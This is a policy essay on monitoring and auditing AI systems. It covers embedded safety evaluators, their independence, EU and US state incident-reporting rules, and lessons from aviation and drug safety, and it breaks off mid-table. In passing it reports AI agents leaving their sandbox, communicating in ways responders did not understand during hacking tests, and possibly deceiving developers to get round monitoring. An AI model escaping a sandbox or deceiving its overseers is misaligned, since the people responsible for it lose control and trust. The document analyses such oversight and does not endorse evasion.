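Apollo's assignment has unusually clear criteria. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. However, the wording of the claims leaves open how much evidence is enough.

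Critics objected mainly to the limits on access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors may examine.

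OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. This is a fair defence of a first trial, but the assessors' access is not the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September.

The alert of 27 June, before the Hugging Face breach, shows why the missing access matters. An assessor who studied only the models and the monitoring system could conclude that detection had worked. To learn why nobody stopped the run, she would need to read the internal messages or talk frankly with the people on call. As thezvi notes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

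Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule helps prevent assessors from publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI block testimony that Apollo cannot corroborate. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, which may also make other employees hesitate to speak. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information with outside safety collaborators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the firings were justified.

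### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

On the day Anthropic appointed Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions, which are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. By October, the letter had more than 200 signatories.

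Accenture appears to break the second condition, because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership from December 2025. Its reports may still be honest, but the partnership gives the firm more to lose from a harsh one. Suppose an evaluator could win $10 million of future business from a developer, and a harsh report would cut its chance of winning it from 90% to 60%. The report would cost the evaluator $3 million on average, even if its fee for the evaluation were fixed.

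Evaluators who take no fee can have a similar problem because they need continued access. METR takes no payment from AI companies but discloses that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship". Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with company employees, and critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring developers from inviting outsiders back. They also said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions in response to OpenAI's feedback.

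The table shows the main options for handling these conflicts.

| Decision | Option | Who favours or uses it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The developer pays | Anthropic, for Accenture's current work | The evaluator may want to keep the client |
| Payment | A shared fund or government pays | Anthropic, for the long term | Nobody has set one up |
| Payment | The evaluator raises its own money | METR; AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers | Donations may not cover every model |
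| Selection | The developer chooses | Anthropic and OpenAI, in practice | It can avoid its toughest critics |
| Publication | The evaluator controls its findings, and the developer removes secrets | OpenAI's stated policy | A secret may be evidence of a risk |
| Publication | The developer approves the report | Anthropic, for evaluators it has not worked with before | It can block criticism |
| Reporting | Findings go to a board committee | The White House accord | The public may never hear of them |

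A shared fund would solve only part of the problem. If the developer can still cancel the evaluator's access, a harsh report remains risky for the evaluator, whoever pays for it. The fund would also have to be large. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, far less than the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest on average.

If a shared fund or a public body assigned evaluators, a developer would find it harder to choose a lenient one. But this would not easily remove personal connections, because people with the right expertise have usually worked with the companies or their staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. Rotating evaluators would help with both problems, although each new team would need time to learn the developer's systems.

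The dispute over publication is mostly about who decides what is confidential. Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, weeks after both had publicly supported evaluators' independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. A sensible safeguard would be for a third person, acceptable to both sides, to rule on disputed passages within a fixed time.

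Embedded evaluators need a duty to report urgent findings as well as a right to publish. If an evaluator sees that agents have left their sandbox, a report three months later will not help anyone stop them. She needs an obligation to alert the company's responders immediately, and a named person outside the project to contact if they do nothing. The bank could write the same duty into its auditor's contract, requiring her to call the head of compliance the same day if she finds that a sanctioned person has an account.

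Under voluntary arrangements, a company can decline to renew a contract that imposes such duties. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

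## How regulators write monitoring rules before methods are settled

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which goes part of the way towards what Kokotajlo wants. Legislators created this duty before there was an agreed way to audit or monitor an AI system. Regulators of AI agents can't name a limit and a laboratory test, as drinking water regulators can for a chemical, so they have tried four other approaches. They can require an outcome, require a process, make companies disclose their own plans, or gather evidence before settling the details.

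### Four kinds of rule

An outcome rule sets the result and leaves the method to the company. Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail for people to trace how the system worked. The text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu specifies no file format and, for most systems, no list of fields. Such a rule can still apply when the technology changes. If the EU had written OpenTelemetry's field names into law in 2024, it would already have had to amend them. But a company can't be sure when it has done enough. A bank that logs only the time and result of each decision could claim to comply, and an inspector who disagreed would have no agreed standard to cite.

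A process rule requires companies to do certain work rather than achieve certain results. Under Article 72 of the AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must write a monitoring plan and collect data on how the systems perform. An inspector can check that the plan exists and that staff follow it, even if nobody knows what detection rate is good enough. Such rules typically fail when companies carefully document the wrong thing. For example, a bank could follow its plan fully, reporting outages and response times every month, and never compare rejection rates by type of name.

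Under a disclosure rule, a company publishes its own plan and the state holds the company to it. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. This approach draws on knowledge that regulators lack and lets outsiders compare the companies. However, a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make few and word them loosely.

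Some evidence suggests that companies word their safety frameworks loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that they broke a commitment. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, a serious gap when the risks are new. The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and involve some subjective judgement. Still, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so immature methods explain only part of the weakness.

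Regulators can also gather evidence first. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials. A company and an authority agree on a plan to develop and test a new system for a limited time before its release, sometimes in real conditions. The authority can then learn about failures it would not have thought to regulate. But the companies that volunteer are probably among the more careful ones, and similar systems outside the sandbox are still used to make decisions in the meantime.

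Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, recommend a gradual approach to incident reporting because it is hard to know in advance which process will work best. A government office could start cheaply by collecting public reports of harm and later consider mandatory reports of major incidents. Stein and colleagues also suggest figures that governments could request from companies, such as how much each industry uses a model and how often applications give it tools. They warn that voluntary requests depend on companies' goodwill, so the results may be biased towards the most cooperative ones.

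### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or pays someone else to, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A bank that buys a finished loan agent is a deployer. If the bank builds the agent itself on top of a general-purpose model, it is usually also the provider and has both sets of duties.

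The monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, and legislators assigned risk levels mainly by task. Some high-risk systems are products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others are used for sensitive tasks listed in Annex III, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Opening an ordinary account is not on the list, so the duties may well not apply to the bank's onboarding agent, but they would apply to an agent that decides on personal loans.

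Logs under Article 12 must help people identify risks and substantial changes in the system, support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer monitor its own use. The EU sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watch list. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act offers no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. OpenTelemetry's default settings would produce automatic logs, but these might not show why a loan agent had gone wrong.

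Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The requirement covers only logs that a company controls, and a bank may never receive some of its supplier's logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

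Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, in proportion to the risks, rather than wait for complaints. Banks can build this into their existing monitoring systems if the protection is equivalent. When banks are deployers, they meet their monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it relies on rules that financial regulators mostly wrote before AI agents existed.

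Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that a link with the AI system is at least reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of the law that harms people in several member states.

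The provider may submit an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule matters particularly for AI agents, because a developer can replace the underlying model overnight. A provider should save the exact model version, instructions and settings before making repairs.

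### The postponed dates and the missing standards

The EU originally planned to apply the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when these were ready, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final law sets fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the requirements will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

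Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the postponement covers the sections on classification, logging and the general duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, so formally they have applied since August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, dates incident reporting for Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, which seems the sensible reading.

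Systems already in use on the new dates remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier could therefore launch a loan agent in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting these duties. If the supplier later changes only the agent's language model, the agent's decisions may change considerably, but it is unclear whether this would count as a significant design change.

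Harmonised standards would help because a company that follows one can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and European bodies have been working on another that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts in 2025, and the July 2026 amendment described the standards for high-risk systems as delayed. Without a harmonised standard, each company has to justify its own choice of log fields.

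Guidance on monitoring plans is also late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish it, three months before the first companies need a plan. The guidance will include a voluntary template instead of the binding one that the original Act called for. This will make it easier for companies to adapt their plans to their own systems, but harder for authorities to compare the plans.

### Separate rules for general-purpose models

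A different part of the AI Act, in force since August 2025, covers general-purpose models, such as the language model inside a loan agent. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, must track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

The Code of Practice, which belongs to this part of the law, is a voluntary document that model providers can sign to help demonstrate compliance. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework. The deadlines for a first incident report range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Code does not cover a bank's duties for its loan agent, and a developer's signature is no evidence that the bank's agent treats applicants fairly.

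### State laws in the US

Three US states have passed laws about the developers of the most capable models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York then amended its RAISE Act to resemble it. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely follow the other two states'. In California, a frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

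| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

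In California and Illinois, the deadline falls to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers will probably follow the shortest deadline, because once they have told Illinois about an incident, they gain little by waiting another 12 days to tell California.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries that result from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the catastrophic risk has materially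 increased. Lawyers could argue over whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies, since nobody was hurt and it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI.

Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists this duty alongside incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The added duty is valuable because many of the failures that developers disclosed in 2026 happened in their own research and testing.

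Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The audit is less voluntary than the White House accord. According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. A court might have to decide whether a partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic counts as a financial interest. Carahsoft also reports that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Any weakness in the framework, such as a promise only to "consider" a pause, therefore also weakens the audit.

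The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. By comparison, the EU's AI Office can charge a company under its supervision up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it resists an investigation or ignores an order. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, that is about $2.7 million a day.

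Illinois will also need competent auditors. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register could help developers and regulators avoid auditors with bad records, but it would not provide the criteria for an audit.

### Singapore's guidelines for banks

Singapore relies more on guidance. In November 2025, its financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines for how financial institutions manage AI risks, including those from AI agents. Under these guidelines, a bank would keep an inventory of its AI uses, rate how much each matters, and choose controls to match, including monitoring after launch. In January 2026, another Singaporean agency published a voluntary framework for agents in all industries. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an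 agent can use, and to keep people accountable for what it does.

A supervisor can revise guidelines faster than a parliament can amend a law, and its examiners can discuss them with each bank. Breaking such guidelines is not an offence in Singapore, but the supervisor can consider a breach when it assesses the bank. Guidelines work best where a supervisor already visits companies regularly, as it does with banks but not with most businesses that use AI agents.

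### If an agent wrongly rejects 400 loan applicants

Suppose a German bank buys a newly released AI loan agent from a software company and launches it on Monday 3 January 2028. Over three weeks the agent wrongly rejects 400 people, or about 19 a day. On 24 January an employee notices that most of them have two surnames, which the agent failed to match with their payslips. Many of these applicants come from Spanish, Portuguese or Latin American families.

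No article lists which fields the logs must contain. To serve the purposes of Article 12, the logs should record at least the agent's version, the documents it read, the result of the name check and the decision. The bank could then find the affected applicants with a simple search.

Whether anyone has to report a serious incident depends on why the agent rejected these people. Nobody died, and losing a loan is probably not serious harm to property. But EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in access to services, including indirect discrimination through a seemingly neutral rule, so the rejections may breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the agent had misread one payroll company's payslips, the same loss to 400 people might not legally count as a serious incident.

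The bank might not know its applicants' ethnic origin, which is sensitive personal data. The Digital Omnibus allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect bias, provided that this is strictly necessary and that they restrict access to the data and later delete it. The table is based on the assumption that the rejections amount to a serious incident.

| When | Who | What |
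|---|---|---|
| 24 January, immediately | Bank | Tells the software company first, then the authority; stops using the agent if it presents a risk |
| By 26 January | Software company | Reports to the authority if this is a widespread infringement |
| By 8 February at the latest | Software company | Reports to the authority in other cases |
| Before any change that could affect the investigation | Software company | Informs the authority |
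| Within seven days of the report | Authority | Takes appropriate measures |
| Until at least early July | Both | Keep the logs from the first day, if they control them |

If the bank can't reach the software company, the reporting duty falls on the bank. If the bank built the agent itself, it has both companies' duties from the start. If the software company had first released the same agent in November 2027, these duties would not apply until the agent was significantly redesigned.

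The reporting deadlines run from the day someone becomes aware of the incident, which favours companies that don't look for incidents. A bank that compared rejection rates by type of name every week could have noticed the problem after about 130 wrong rejections, while one that never compared them might never have anything to report. The duty to monitor should prevent this, but the AI Act sets neither a monitoring frequency nor a minimum detection rate.

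None of the three US state laws would cover such a case, because the bank is not a frontier developer and the harm is not catastrophic. An older US law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, would help more because it entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. An applicant who learns that the bank "could not verify her income" can reply that her payslip was in order. Her reply gives the bank another way to discover the fault without a new monitoring method.

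### What counts as an incident

The loan case would appear in some collections of AI incidents and not in others:

| Collection or definition | Does the loan case count? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit | Yes, if someone publishes an account; the database accepts alleged harm |
| OECD's AI incidents monitor, which uses software to search the news | Probably, if the press covers it |
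| Serious incident under the AI Act | Only if the rejections breached fundamental-rights obligations |
| Critical safety incident in California | No |
| Control incident in the US agencies' 2026 guidance | No, because the agent had permission to reject people |

According to Stein and colleagues, databases built by civil society rely on public channels. They could easily miss 400 polite rejection letters, while a chatbot's embarrassing joke might attract dozens of articles. The databases are therefore useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but are poor evidence of how often each kind occurs.

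Even if two databases both included the loan case, one might count a single faulty agent and the other 400 harmed applicants. Neither number is enough to calculate the error rate, because 400 wrong rejections would be 10% of 4,000 decisions but 0.1% of 400,000. A report should therefore also state how many decisions the system made in the same period.

Some differences between definitions are reasonable because, as Stein and colleagues point out, incident reporting can aim at learning or at accountability. A database for learning should include near misses and doubtful cases. If every doubtful case could lead to a fine, companies would probably report fewer of them, which is one reason aviation also has confidential reporting. Illinois applies a similar idea to individuals, with confidential channels and protections for employees who raise safety concerns, as described in Morrison Foerster's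 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* invited comments until 7 November. The Commission hopes to make EU reports compatible with the OECD's common reporting framework.

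### Whether a legal duty can create the missing tools

Critics object that legislators have required monitoring that nobody knows how to do, which is the gap Gauci described. A company could spend heavily on compliance without learning whether its system harms anyone.

One argument for writing rules early is that companies will not pay for better tools until the law gives them a reason. US car emissions law is a good precedent. In 1970, Congress demanded cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants within a few years, although carmakers did not have the technology. The government later postponed the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. However, regulators could already measure exhaust emissions, so everyone could tell whether a device worked. This is often not possible with AI agents because the methods for measuring them are missing.

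The EU's experience so far gives the reply little support. Two years after the AI Act entered into force, the standards were still late and legislators had postponed the duties. This does not show that legal pressure fails, because that pressure had barely begun and the postponement has reduced it further.

The objection is strongest for duties that depend on detecting subtle failures. Companies can already keep traces, save model versions, name a responsible person and report a known incident within 15 days, but they have no dependable way to detect every kind of drift or unfair decision. Regulators could enforce the first group of duties now. For the detection duties, they could ask each company to test its monitors on staged failures and report the results and the kinds of failure it did not test.

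Inspectors' requests will also influence which tools companies buy. Suppliers will sell software that writes monitoring plans if inspectors ask only to see a plan. But if inspectors pick one rejected applicant and give a bank a day to produce the full trace of her case, the bank will need records its staff can find and understand.

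## Which lessons from earlier technologies carry over

Airlines, drug makers, stock exchanges and banks have relied on technology whose failures nobody could list in advance. Each industry now has a monitoring system that could serve as a model for AI. These systems took between 16 months and 14 years to build, and the evidence that they work is much stronger for some than for others. Stein and colleagues looked to several of these industries for ideas. They judge that monitoring products in use has been at least partly effective there, and more effective when it leads to follow-up action.

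### Aviation: flight recorders and independent investigators

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954, one broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets. Engineers did not know the cause, so they modified the parts they suspected. Passenger flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

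British investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights, until the cabin burst. The test and wreckage from the seabed pointed to metal fatigue, in which cracks grow a little with each flight, and the engineers had modified the wrong things. OpenAI took a similar risk in July 2026, with less serious results, when it restarted its hacking tests before the people in charge knew how the agents had been communicating.

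Investigators had no recording of either Comet's last minutes. David Warren, a chemist at an Australian government laboratory who had worked on the Comet problem, proposed a device to preserve the crew's voices and the instrument readings, and built a prototype within a few years. Australian pilots objected to being recorded at work. The United States began requiring data recorders on large turbine-powered airliners in 1958, and voice recorders in the 1960s. Early data recorders scratched five quantities onto metal foil: time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. New American airliners must now record at least 88.

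Aviation regulators specify a minimum list of data fields to record, which the EU's AI Act does not do for most AI systems. They also had to learn how long to keep the data. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The plane landed safely, but the voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and it recorded over the event because nobody switched it off. Congress has since required 25 hours on new airliners. A deployer can lose evidence in the same way if it deletes an agent's traces before anyone complains.

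A recorder is of little use unless someone has the right to examine it. The US created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and made it fully independent of the transport department in 1975. The NTSB can demand records but can't fine anyone or write safety rules, so it has no regulations of its own to defend. Manufacturers' engineers help establish the facts because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB keeps lawyers and insurers out of the investigation, writes the analysis itself and decides what to publish. By contrast, OpenAI chose the dates that outside investigators examined in the Hugging Face incident.

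Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell about 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Flight recorders and accident investigators contributed to this, but so did better engines, warning systems and training. Stein and colleagues cite research finding that accident monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This suggests that investigators' findings help mainly where airlines and governments have the money and authority to act on them.

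The NTSB has already investigated a failure of an AI system. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the car's records, its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The NTSB also examined the company and found that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the test system was driving, that the employee at the wheel had been looking at her phone, and that the company's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.

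This case is good evidence that aviation's method can work on AI, at least when there is a detailed record and an independent body with legal powers. But nobody could overlook this failure, and many AI failures are harder to notice. Wrongful loan rejections, for example, are much less likely to prompt an investigation.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to TWA's.

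The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, therefore took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, 16 months after the crash.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of an incident. Analysts may phone for details. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. They warn the authorities about urgent hazards and put the edited report in a public database.

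The FAA gives limited immunity to people who report their violations to NASA within ten days. It will not fine them or suspend their licences, but it can still record a violation that it learns about from another source. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or people who were unqualified or had broken the rules in the previous five years. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it immediately, before she knows whether anyone noticed.

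NASA now receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year. It warns against using them to estimate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary and a rise may mean only that more pilots have heard about the reporting system. The system is useful because staff in one place can recognise the same mistake in reports from several airlines before it causes a fatal accident.

AI companies have near misses too, such as the alert of 27 June 2026 that OpenAI's responders investigated without stopping the test. But a reporting system like the pilots' would have to offer AI engineers a different kind of protection. The FAA's promise is valuable to pilots because they need a licence. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, so the system would have to protect them from their employers. Illinois has begun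 to do this with new protections for employees who raise safety concerns.

Incident reports would also be harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual training failure may identify the company and perhaps the team. A confidential reporting system might therefore work better at first for companies that deploy models than for those that train them. Hundreds of banks may use similar agents, so a report that an agent sent a letter to the wrong person would reveal little about who filed the report.

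### Medicines: collecting doctors' suspicions

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe malformations, especially of the arms and legs, in around 10,000 children worldwide. The manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after doctors there and in Australia separately noticed the connection. Most doctors saw only one or two cases, and no office collected their observations.

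Britain began its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, about two and a half years after thalidomide was withdrawn. Doctors filled in a card when they suspected that a drug had harmed a patient, and they did not need proof. The World Health Organization started pooling reports from ten countries in 1968. Its database now contains more than 30 million reports.

Nobody can read that many reports one by one, so regulators use statistics to decide which ones to examine. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares how often a reaction appears in the reports about one drug with how often it appears in the reports about all other drugs:

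PRR = (a / A) / (c / C)

Here A is the number of reports about the drug, a is how many of them mention the reaction, and C and c are the same two numbers for all other drugs. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug, 30 of which mention liver damage, and 20,000 reports about all other drugs, 100 of which mention liver damage. The ratio is (30/1,000) / (100/20,000) = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6.

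Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) described the method for the Yellow Card data. They looked for reactions with at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, and a standard statistical test result that made chance an unlikely explanation. They tried it on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17%, or about 80, needed further investigation. This is a useful result for such a simple calculation, given the large number of reports it started from.

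A PRR of 6 does not mean the new drug is six times as likely to damage the liver. If a newspaper story about rashes prompted doctors to send in another 2,000 reports about the drug, all mentioning only rashes, the PRR for liver damage would fall from 6 to 2, although the drug had not changed.

The ratio also leaves out how many people took the drug. Thirty cases of liver damage among 10,000 patients would be alarming, while 30 among three million might be fewer than doctors would expect without the drug. The 30 reports also don't include every case. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, 30 reports would correspond to 500 cases. The middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%, which would mean about 170 to 1,500 cases.

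Such reports have still led to many drug withdrawals. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied 462 medicines withdrawn in at least one country because of side effects, and found that in 72% of cases the supporting evidence was anecdotal reports. But the median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and this delay had not consistently shortened over time.

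Reporting works best for harms that are unusual enough to make a doctor suspicious. It worked poorly for Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004 that increased the risk of heart attacks. Many patients who take painkillers are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor had little reason to blame the drug in any one case. Merck withdrew Vioxx after the risk showed up in a clinical trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since built Sentinel, a system that analyses insurance claims and other health data. It counts the patients who received each drug, including those who never had a problem.

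### A side-effect ratio for AI agents

A regulator could calculate the same ratio for complaints about AI agents. Suppose sending personal data to the wrong person accounts for 30 of the 1,000 complaints about one company's agent and 100 of the 20,000 complaints about all other agents. The PRR is again 6, so the company's agent looks worse than the others.

Now suppose the regulator learns that this agent handled 10 million tasks and the others handled 20 million between them. The agent leaked data in 3 reported cases per million tasks and the others in 5 per million, so its reported leak rate was below average. Leaks made up a large share of its complaints only because it attracted few complaints of other kinds.

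The use of AI agents is easier to measure than the use of medicines. A drug company knows how many packets it sold but not who took the tablets, while the software that runs an agent can count every task. However, companies seldom share these counts. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could follow the example of Britain's statistics office, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. A count of tasks by model version would require no customer data.

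The reports are a harder problem. Patients usually know which medicine they took, but a rejected applicant may not know that an AI agent made the decision and cannot find out which version it was. The bank could print a reference number on each letter that its staff can match to the trace. When someone complained, a regulator could then ask the bank which version it had used.

Even so, regulators would learn more from complaints about errors like the leaked letter, which the recipient can recognise as a mistake, than about wrongful rejections. A person who is wrongly rejected may not know it, much as it was hard for a patient who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx to know whether the drug had caused it, so the bank would still need its random re-checks.

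### Stock markets: one record of every order

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Investors could trade the same share on many exchanges, each with its own records. US regulators took almost five months to publish their full account. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* quotes the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the markets, calling its existing data systems "outdated and inadequate".

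The SEC's main tool was an electronic version of a paper questionnaire. It identified buyers and sellers but covered only completed trades, so it could not show orders that a trader had placed to mislead others and then cancelled. The exchanges kept records of orders, but combining them was slow and often went wrong, partly because the records did not always have a field in common.

Less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which would track every order from when a broker received it until it was filled or cancelled. Each company that handles an order assigns it an identifier, and a central database links these identifiers into one chain. The result is much like the trace of an AI agent's task, except that thousands of companies contribute steps.

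The project took 14 years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the audit trail |
| 2012 | The SEC orders the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to plan it |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves their plan |
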